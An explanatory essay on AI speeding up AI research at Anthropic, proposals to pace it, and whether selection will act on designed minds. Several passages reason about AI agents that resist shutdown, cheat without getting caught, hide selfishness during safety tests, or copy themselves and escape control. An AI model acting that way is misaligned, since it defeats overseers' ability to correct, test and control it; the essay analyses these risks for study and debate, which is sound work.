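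Anthropic also tests Claude on research itself. Each new model has to make a small AI training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

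Choosing what to do next is harder for models. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025. The figure overstates how well the models choose, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher did badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time.

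None of these figures measures how fast AI as a whole is improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure that by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was rising 1.9 times as fast as in that earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

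The team was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause of the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might explain why the acceleration started but not why it lasted. METR tentatively estimates that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research, mostly as an assistant to people.

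The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its direction. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also put little weight on informal staff polls, in which people using the newest internal model said they were up to 12 times as productive.

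Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes would show others how to go faster.

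The result still surprised some well-informed people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful in AI research may soon be harder to measure, because models are becoming too capable for the existing tests.

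### From eight times the code to twice the pace

Eight times as much code can yield only twice the progress. Suppose coding was half of a researcher's job, and output rises with the square root of coding and the square root of everything else. Eight times the code, with the other work unchanged, then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research output. But research also needs computing power for experiments. If people's work counts for 55 per cent and computing for 45 per cent, and computing stays the same, the overall pace is multiplied by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. These proportions are plausible guesses, and a good deal of the extra code may be padding.

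The calculation shows why bottlenecks matter so much. Anthropic has already run into one, since its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Claude now also reviews every change. Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

Computing power may be a harder limit. In their 2025 paper "Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?", the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. Researchers can do so easily in the basic model, but hardly at all in a second model that accounts for frontier experiments needing ever more computing. If the second model is right, a million brilliant AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. METR saw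 no sign that computing, data or a lack of new ideas would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the result.

Economists often measure the return in a slightly different way from *k*. They ask how many times software becomes twice as efficient for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. Call that number *r*. If AI does all the research, computing power is fixed but not a bottleneck, and better software means proportionally more research, then each doubling takes

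2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. At an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the last, so progress accelerates. At 0.8, each takes about 19 per cent more, and progress slows down without ever stopping. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, have estimated an *r* of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. For AI in general, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought put it at about 1.2 in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both an explosion and a fizzle.

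METR's findings don't show whether the acceleration will compound, because a single year of doubled progress is consistent with both compounding and a one-off boost. Suppose Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. If the pace doubles again each time it makes that much progress, the same amount will next take six months, then three, and on paper progress becomes infinite within a year. If AI has instead given research a one-off boost, that amount will keep taking a year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

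Cotra also thinks that Anthropic has already passed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Shortly before its stock market debut, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, but finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

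The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028.

### Slowing the loop

Amodei now wants to slow this process down, although his company is one of those driving it. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that safety work needed time to keep up.

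In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into proposals for legislation. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI for routine jobs such as filtering data. At the other end, which he calls full recursive self-improvement, each model would build its successor without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

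He proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which companies could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future models. Anthropic will voluntarily try a shorter period, waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

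The 14-day wait would probably have a larger effect than the six-week training delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of how AI research might become automated, built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the acceleration, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months.

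A training delay happens once, and researchers can do other work in the meantime, but a waiting period recurs in every round and matters more as the rounds get shorter. If the first round takes 180 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten rounds take about 360 days without a wait and about 500 with a 14-day wait after each. The wait lengthens the last five rounds from 11 days in total to 81. This example overstates the effect, because companies can keep doing research with their older models while they wait, but it shows how a fixed delay can keep a process from speeding up indefinitely.

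Critics think the delay is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that only six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the most dangerous level of ability, in which case the waits would total at most 84 days. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

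Limiting the pace of AI development also requires a way to measure it. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published figures for how its models' perplexity after pretraining has changed over time, asked other companies to do the same, and suggested using this measure to pace AI development. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and equals e raised to the power of the model's average error. A model with an average error of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The measure is simple and hard to mistake for marketing, but companies would have to agree on which text to use for the test, and it would not capture what a model learns after pretraining.

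## What it would mean for the evolutionary era to end

For about four billion years, everything on Earth that could sense, learn or plan was a product of evolution. That era may be ending if minds take over the design of minds. People who say it is ending may mean that selection will stop acting, that it will no longer be the main source of new complex design, or that it will no longer determine which kinds of being prevail.

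Any of these could happen without the others. Breeders long ago became the main source of new kinds of dog, but a puppy with a bad heart can still die of it. Likewise, engineers could design every new machine while competition between machines determined which kinds lasted.

### From Butler to Sutton

The idea is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler set it out in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, *Darwin among the Machines*. He suggested that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection had done for plants and animals. Watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. Butler thought people were creating their own successors, which would eventually keep us much as we keep horses and dogs. They would treat us kindly because they would need us to build and repair them.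 He did not suggest that selection would stop acting on animals.

The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin made a similar forecast in *Artificial Life* (1990). They expected that within 50 to 100 years people would create organisms that could reproduce and evolve, either in computers or in living cells. A giraffe can't lengthen its offspring's necks by stretching its own, but one that understood its genome could rewrite it for the next generation. They expected this ability to speed up evolution about as much as culture had. On their account, evolution would continue, with foresight replacing random mutation.

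In *The Darwinian Interlude* (MIT Technology Review, 2005), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that the evolutionary era had already ended. He drew on the microbiologist Carl Woese's proposal that early life was a community of cells that shared genes freely, before there were separate species. When biologists compare the genomes of ancient lineages, they find many genes that passed between lineages, and more of them the further back they look. In Dyson's retelling, one unusually efficient cell eventually stopped sharing its genes, and its descendants became the first species. Evolution then slowed for two or three billion years, until humans began to dominate the biosphere about 10,000 years ago. Ideas now spread between cultures as genes once spread between cells, and genetic engineers have started moving genes between species again.

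Dyson uses "Darwinian" to mean competition between species that don't interbreed, which is much narrower than natural selection. Even in Woese's early community, cells that copied themselves faster would have left more descendants. Selection therefore began before Dyson's interlude, and nothing in his account implies that it stops afterwards.

In *Consilience* (1999), the biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote that humanity was about to "decommission natural selection", at least for itself. The book's last chapter, *To What End?*, divides human evolution into three periods. In the first, which covers nearly all of our history, selection removed harmful genes without anyone's knowledge. In the second, medicine began to shield people from the effects of those genes. Babies who inherit two copies of the faulty gene behind phenylketonuria, for example, can suffer severe brain damage, but a special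 diet prevents it. In the third, which Wilson expected some time this century, people would change the genes themselves. He predicted that they would do little more than repair defects, for fear of ceasing to be human.

The physicist Max Tegmark classifies life by how much of itself it can design. In Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, an extract from his 2017 book, bacteria are Life 1.0 because both their bodies and their behaviour evolved. People are Life 2.0 because our bodies evolved but we learn languages, skills and ideas. Tegmark calls these our software and regards them as largely designed. Life 3.0 would design its hardware too. He considers our biological evolution "almost irrelevant" already because knowledge grows so much faster, which could be true even if natural selection were acting as strongly as ever. "Designed" is also a poor description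 of skills like preparing bitter manioc, which can develop through trial and error without anyone understanding why they work.

Sutton's version covers the whole universe. In the interview with Patel, he named four great stages: stars, planets, life and designed entities. He thinks AIs may eventually design other AIs without any replication, and that power will pass to AIs or to people whose minds AI has enhanced.

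### Are people still evolving?

Selection would stop in a population only if everyone had the same number of surviving children, or if the differences had nothing to do with genes. The geneticist James Crow measured the opportunity for selection as

*I* = *D*/(1 − *D*) + *V*/*x*²,

where *D* is the share of people who die before adulthood, *x* is the average number of children a woman has, and *V* is the variance in that number. If half of all children die, the first term is 1. If one in a hundred dies, it is about 0.01. Modern medicine has nearly eliminated this term in rich countries, but people still differ in how many children they have.

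Selection continued after the date Dyson gives for the end of the Darwinian era. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, 2026) studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. For each of nearly 10 million genetic variants, they tested whether when a person lived helped predict which version they carried, after allowing for ancestry and migration. They found 479 places in the genome where the probability of consistent selection over the past 10,000 years was above 99 per cent. A 2024 study had found only 21 such places.

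The typical advantage was 0.86 per cent, enough to double the ratio of one version to the other in about 80 generations. Some genes changed much faster. A version of an immune gene that raises the risk of coeliac disease rose from near zero to about 20 per cent in 4,000 years. A version of another gene, one that makes tuberculosis more likely, spread for about 6,000 years and then declined for 3,000, perhaps because the diseases people encountered had changed. The team found no sign that selection had weakened in historical times.

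Researchers study whether selection is acting now by comparing how many children living people have, because ancient DNA can't show this. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, used data on 409,629 British people and found that genetic scores that predict more education, higher earnings and better health also predicted fewer children. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, found that women with only primary education had about 0.4 more children on average than women with higher education. Among men born since the 1950s, those with higher education had the most children, although missing records of fathers may exaggerate this. These educational differences cause genetic change only as far as genes influence how long people study.

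Selection seems to have changed direction in some respects. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* (2025) describes about 15,000 English wills from the sixteenth to the twentieth century, in which the richest men left nearly twice as many children as the poorest. After industrialisation, higher income became associated with having fewer children in much of the world.

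Henneberg and Rühli argue in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (2026) that birth control has almost ended selection on the biological ability to have children, because couples now have as many as they want rather than as many as they can. That seems plausible, but their evidence is thin. The second term in Crow's formula was 0.26 in a nineteenth-century Polish village and 0.10 among 31 Polish schoolteachers in 1978, but 0.42 in another rural Polish community in 1963.

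They also project that by about 2300 nobody will be able to conceive without medical help. This appears to rest on a mistake. Their formula increases childlessness in every generation by an amount based on the level at which a harmful recessive gene eventually settles, but the rise per generation is far smaller. At their mutation rate of 1 in 100,000, a gene that selection had stopped removing would become more common by about 0.001 percentage points per generation.

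### Choosing and editing embryos

Wilson's third period has barely begun. Clinics can test IVF embryos for diseases caused by a single gene, and a few companies sell scores that combine many genes to predict traits such as height. In 2019 the geneticist Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that picking the highest-scoring of about ten embryos, rather than one at random, would add roughly 2.5 centimetres of height or 2.5 IQ points. Better scores have probably raised those figures. But IVF accounts for fewer than one in a hundred births worldwide, so even a large effect per child would hardly change the species yet.

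Choosing embryos would not end selection either, because it is a form of breeding. The philosopher David Pearce, in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, describes parents' choices as a new selection pressure that replaces blind selection. Wilson forecast restraint, but Pearce expects parents to choose ever happier and cleverer children. He thinks the full effects would take hundreds or thousands of years.

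Gene editing is closer to design. Doctors already edit blood-forming cells to treat sickle-cell disease, but patients don't pass those changes on to their children. In the best-known attempt to make an inherited change, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos to try to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. He announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from the embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

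Natural selection had already spread a broken version of CCR5. Akbari and colleagues found that its frequency in West Eurasia rose from about 2 per cent to about 8 per cent between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago. HIV did not exist then, so the broken gene presumably protected people from some other infection. He Jiankui made his change in one generation, but the twins' edits did not match the natural version, and nobody knew what side effects they might have.

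### Where new design comes from

Dyson wrote that culture evolves a thousand times faster than species do, but he offered no measurement. In a longer essay for The New York Review of Books (2007), he added that creating a new crop now takes a decade instead of a millennium, and gave herbicide-resistant soybeans as an example. The gene that makes most of those soybeans resistant came from a bacterium living in the waste of a factory that made the herbicide. Natural selection had already produced the resistance, and engineers moved the gene into a plant.

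One way to compare objects with animals' bodies is to measure how quickly their dimensions change. If a measurement goes from *x*₁ to *x*₂ in *t* million years, the rate is ln(*x*₂/*x*₁)/*t*, in units called darwins. A style of pot whose rim thickens from 5 to 6 millimetres in a century changes at about 1,800 darwins. If the rim returns to 5 millimetres over the next century, the rate over the two centuries is zero. Because such reversals cancel out over longer periods, shorter periods tend to give faster rates, and records of technology mostly cover short periods. In 2012 the archaeologist Charles Perreault corrected for this and still found that technologies had changed faster than animals' bodies. However, these rates measure changes in dimensions, which can happen without any new complex design.

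Counting information comes closer, but the answer depends almost entirely on which species you count. If there are 10 million species of plants and animals, each with one generation a year, and each gains the 1 bit per generation that Worden's limit allows, together they gain 1.25 megabytes a year. A programmer who writes 10,000 lines of code a year produces perhaps 100 kilobytes after compression, so about a dozen programmers could keep up. Some biologists have estimated that there are also a trillion species of microbes. If each goes through a thousand generations a year, including them raises the total to 125 terabytes, and matching that would take more than a billion programmers. The bits also aren't equivalent, since selection keeps a bit because it helps an organism, while a line of code may do nothing useful.

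Nobody can say with much confidence whether people or natural selection now produce more new design overall. The answer is much clearer for new kinds of mind, where human design is already the faster source. Natural selection took about 6 million years to turn an ape into a person, while engineers took about a decade to go from programs that could barely write a paragraph to ones that prove long-standing conjectures. The engineers did, however, start from what evolved minds had learned.

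### Whether competition would still pick the winners

Sutton thinks that succession is inevitable, and he gave Patel a four-step argument:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

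The last step in Sutton's argument describes a competition. Even if engineers or AIs designed every new mind, the minds that prevailed would be the ones that gained the most power, whether or not this counted as natural selection in the strict sense. To end this competition, somebody would have to choose which minds should exist and be able to enforce the choice, and Sutton claims in his first step that nobody can. His argument therefore implies that selection would stop being the main process that designs minds but would continue among the minds that engineers and AIs design.

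The conclusion is also less certain than he suggests. Among people, the cleverest do not reliably gain power, because power also depends on property, law and armies. Chimpanzees offer Sutton better support, since their survival now depends largely on what humans, a cleverer species, decide. As for his first step, countries can sometimes restrain a technology without a common government. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those chemicals had affordable substitutes, though, and a country that gave up superintelligence would be giving up far more.

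### Pride and resistance

Sutton says that if we take the point of view of the universe, we should be proud of giving rise to designed minds. Farmer and Belin wrote that no species lasts forever, and that shunning artificial life without deeper thought reflects "a shallow anthropocentrism". Butler, in a letter that is partly a joke, told much the same story about machines succeeding us but drew the opposite moral and called for war to the death against them. He wrote that people should destroy every machine, and that if they could not, their servitude had already begun.

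The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, argued in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics* that moral progress depends on combating the "cosmic process", by which he meant nature's struggle for existence. He later compared civilisation to a garden. Gardeners are products of nature too, but they keep out the weeds, and if they stop work the garden soon disappears. Huxley also warned against looking to evolution for moral guidance, because cruelty and sympathy both evolved.

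For the same reason, the fact that something evolved is no reason to fight it, since parents' love for their children evolved too. Huxley needed a moral premise, that suffering and ruthlessness are bad, and he plainly held it. Sutton needs one too, because a transition can be large without being good. More than two billion years ago, bacteria that released oxygen transformed the planet and probably poisoned many other microbes. Long before Darwin, Hume made the general point that no statement about what ought to happen follows merely from statements about what does happen. Kaufman (2013), in *The Evolutionary Ethics of E. O. Wilson*, recalls a bad case of ignoring this point, in which the Social Darwinists applied natural selection to social and political institutions and eugenicists took up their supposedly scientific claims.

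Sutton does make a value judgement, that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", and this makes him open to change. Patel replied that it depends on the change, and pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was a change too. Huxley's garden suggests a more selective attitude. Gardening is a kind of design, so someone who agreed with Huxley could happily let design replace selection as the source of new minds. But they would have reason to resist letting the world go to whoever gains the most power, because that would be a return to the struggle for existence.

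Sutton also said that we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring. Patel, who accepted all four steps of the argument, was not reassured. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of them. He wanted people to give AIs good values, much as parents try to raise honest children without planning their whole lives. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but agreed that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. That is a large concession, because if people have no common view of how to run the world, as his argument assumes, many of them will not have volunteered for the change.

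Pearce rejects replacement by AI for a different reason. He welcomes the end of Darwinian life because of the suffering in it, but expects our successors to be our own genetically altered descendants, closely linked to AI. He thinks digital computers are not conscious and that nobody knows how to make them so. If he is right, a world with only AIs in it would contain no one to enjoy it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared such a world to a Disneyland without children. Pearce's objection would fail if AIs turned out to be conscious, which nobody can currently rule out.

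Loyalty to other people would still be another reason to refuse to hand over the world, however impressive the successors might be. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who came to take charge of human affairs. He thought any human who supported them could fairly be asked which side they were on. Williams denied that the universe has a point of view, so there is no outside standpoint from which loyalty to other people looks like a mistake. That loyalty would not excuse cruelty to an AI that could suffer.

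## Whether natural selection would act on designed minds

Designed minds could still compete with each other. In January 2004, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Perry Metzger argued on the SL4 mailing list about whether this would keep evolution going. Metzger thought that ending natural selection would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation", because selection happens wherever several actors compete for limited resources and can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that a noticeable amount of selection also requires frequent deaths, substantial variation, large differences in reproduction, a correlation between those differences and inherited traits, and many generations.

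In a post headed *Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, Metzger (2004) disputed nearly every item on this list. He wrote that many single-celled organisms evolve despite having no fixed lifespan, that slight advantages compound, and that Russian breeders had changed wild animals dramatically in about a dozen generations. He expected future beings to design their descendants, but thought competition would still select among the results, as it does among companies and investment strategies.

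Metzger was probably thinking of the Siberian fox experiment, which began in 1959. It produced tame foxes quickly because the breeders let only a small minority, the tamest, reproduce. So a dozen generations can be enough, but only if selection is very strong.

### How much selection?

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), where he complained that Metzger had never said how much selection to expect. To answer that, he used an equation by the population geneticist George Price. In its simplest form, the average value of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together. The full Price equation adds a term for imperfect inheritance:

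change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w* × *d*)/*W*.

Here *z* is an individual's trait, *w* is the number of copies the individual leaves, *W* is the average of *w*, and *d* is the average difference between the copies' trait and the original's. E is the average over the whole population. The equation doesn't refer to genes, so it applies to software as well as animals.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 AI agents tend to resist shutdown, so *z* is 1 for them and 0 for the rest. The resisters leave 1.1 copies each and the others leave one. If every copy is faithful, the Price equation's second term, which measures changes during copying, is zero. The first term, which measures selection, is about 0.016, so the share of resisters rises from 20 per cent to 21.6 per cent. But if half the resisters' copies lack the tendency, the second term is about −0.108 and the share falls to 10.8 per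 cent, even though resisters still leave more copies than the others.

With faithful copying, a 10 per cent advantage multiplies the ratio of resisters to others by 1.1 in each generation. To go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, the ratio has to grow 9,801 times, which takes

ln 9,801 / ln 1.1 ≈ 96 generations.

A design that leaves 10% more copies than its rivals each generation takes about 96 generations to grow from 1% of the population to 99%. One that leaves twice as many copies takes about 13 generations, and one that leaves ten times as many takes four. If a new model comes out every six months, 96 generations take 48 years, and developers would presumably have redesigned everything several times by then. If an agent copies itself every hour, 96 generations take four days.

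Yudkowsky's main example of weak selection is the corporation. Corporations compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new ones, but a spin-off doesn't inherit much, because the parent company's chief executive can't be copied. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection can't accumulate for more than about four generations. People also do most of the design work. An inventor may contribute an idea that takes a thousand bits to describe, whereas selection contributes one bit if half of all new companies fail.

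His other example is the nanodevice, a hypothetical microscopic machine that copies itself. Such machines might evolve little, even though they could inherit their instructions perfectly. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had suggested encrypting the instructions so that changing one bit would scramble all of them, and hardly any copying error would produce a working variant. The machines might also run out of material too soon to evolve much. Starting from one machine weighing a trillionth of a gram, a population that doubled each round would match the mass of the Earth after about 132 rounds. There would then be no more generations unless some of the machines broke down and freed their atoms.

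Like nanodevices, AI models can be copied almost perfectly, and computers can check the copies, so inheritance is much more faithful than it is for corporations. New variants will therefore come mostly from people or other AIs who change a copy on purpose, and these changes will typically be much larger than a mutation.

Yudkowsky concluded that selection can produce complex adaptations only if all his conditions hold through many generations. A commenter pointed out that selection can matter without producing anything complex. For example, each nanodevice in a swarm might have a switch that stops it from copying itself. If the switch fails in one device out of a billion, and that device and its descendants double each round, they will equal all the others in number after 30 rounds. A single mutation is enough because the engineers had already built everything else the runaway device needed.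 Similarly, selection would not have to produce planning or persuasion in designed minds if engineers had supplied them. It could spread whichever version used them to get itself copied.

### Competition and selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks economic and military competition will provide this kind of selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. AI agents will vary because companies and armies want them for different jobs. Later agents will resemble earlier ones because developers modify old models, reuse their training data or imitate their behaviour. And some agents will spread more widely than others.

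Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfish agents. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has all the first one's options and some extra ones, so on average it should make more money, and other companies will copy it. Competition also pushes companies to check their agents' work less often and to let them make bigger decisions. Eventually, he argues, AIs will design other AIs, generations will take minutes, and the original designers' intentions will stop mattering. Even if some developers build altruistic AIs, he expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

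Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. He says an AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense. By that definition, a spreadsheet program may be selfish too. But the catastrophe he fears requires agents that deceive people and seek power, and competition favours such agents only if deception gives them an advantage.

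Whether cheating spreads depends partly on enforcement. Suppose that cheating earns an agent 10 per cent more copies, but that regulators or customers catch one cheat in five and have it withdrawn. Cheats then leave 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 copies for every copy an honest agent leaves, and they die out. With a 10 per cent gain, cheating spreads only if the chance of withdrawal is below about 9 per cent. Hendrycks is right that some harmful traits help a product spread. He notes that an AI can succeed by being useful to its user, or by only appearing to be. But we can't infer from his argument how often the appearance of usefulness will be enough.

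### Breeding is selection too

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but think we can infer very little from this about what AI will be like. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because when dogs bite, people kill them or keep them from breeding.

Boudry and Friederich rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Populations differ in how faithfully their members are copied, how smoothly fitness changes as a design changes, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Empires and most computer viruses are marginal cases, because an empire can outgrow its rivals without reproducing, and most computer viruses reproduce but don't mutate. A population of wild animals is much closer to the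 standard case.

AI development is a marginal case of natural selection in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from each other, so lines of descent mix, and engineers can replace a whole design instead of adjusting it slightly. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide what to keep. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, and their test for it is who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Current AI systems easily meet this test, because companies decide which models to develop and release.

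A domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for killing. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want, and that there is no general tendency towards selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks's point about competition with the history of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become far safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous and regulators investigate every crash. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to expensive legal settlements that helped to bankrupt it. This is a good reply to the claim that competition always makes technology more dangerous, but it is less reassuring about AI. Airline passengers share the risk of a crash and will pay to avoid it, while much of the harm from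 a misbehaving AI could fall on people who never bought it. Boudry and Friederich themselves add that AI is much harder to regulate than an aeroplane, since it has so many uses and nobody fully understands how it works.

Another objection is that a clever AI could work out what its breeders want and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would already have to be selfish to pretend for selfish reasons, so pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is correct, but selfishness could have another source. Many researchers argue that an AI with almost any goal has some reason to preserve itself and gain resources. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave this idea, known as instrumental convergence, aside. If even a few AIs became selfish this way, testing could favour the ones that hide it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous and only one of the 10 behaves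 well during tests. A developer who discards every model that misbehaves removes nine of the dangerous models but keeps the one that hides its selfishness.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

The argument resumed in April 2026, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels. The paper defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, and it distinguishes two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria of success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, AIs copy themselves and selection comes from an open environment.

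Experiments with very simple programs show why they worry about the ecosystem scenario. In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that copied itself, and ran it in a simulated computer called Tierra, where programs competed for memory and processing time. Mutation soon produced parasites with only 45 instructions, which could no longer copy themselves on their own and used their neighbours' copying code instead. Other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. None of these programs was intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, similarly notes that the rabies virus manipulates much cleverer animals.

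Boudry agrees about ecosystems, but in his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he denies that AI is close to becoming one. Müller and colleagues had pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own software, as a step in that direction. Boudry replies that people chose the tests that decided which of its versions survived, so the process counts as breeding. He later condensed the essay into *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter to the same journal.

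Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about whether breeding itself is safe. Farmers have bred cows for milk, which doesn't help a cow escape, but AI companies select for intelligence, which might well help an AI do so. Müller and colleagues therefore expect selection to weaken the control that makes breeding possible. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which have become far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. This is a weak comparison, because a chess program can only choose chess moves. An agent that can write code and use the internet has many more ways to get round an obstacle, and companies reward agents for doing so.

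Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and different users will select for different things. Boudry says that this was just as true of medieval farmers, who bred crops in many directions without a central plan, and that such variety makes it less likely that all AIs will turn out selfish. He is right that having many breeders isn't the same as having none, but there can be a problem when only some AIs are selfish. If one careless user breeds an AI that can copy itself, its descendants may spread even if everyone else is careful.

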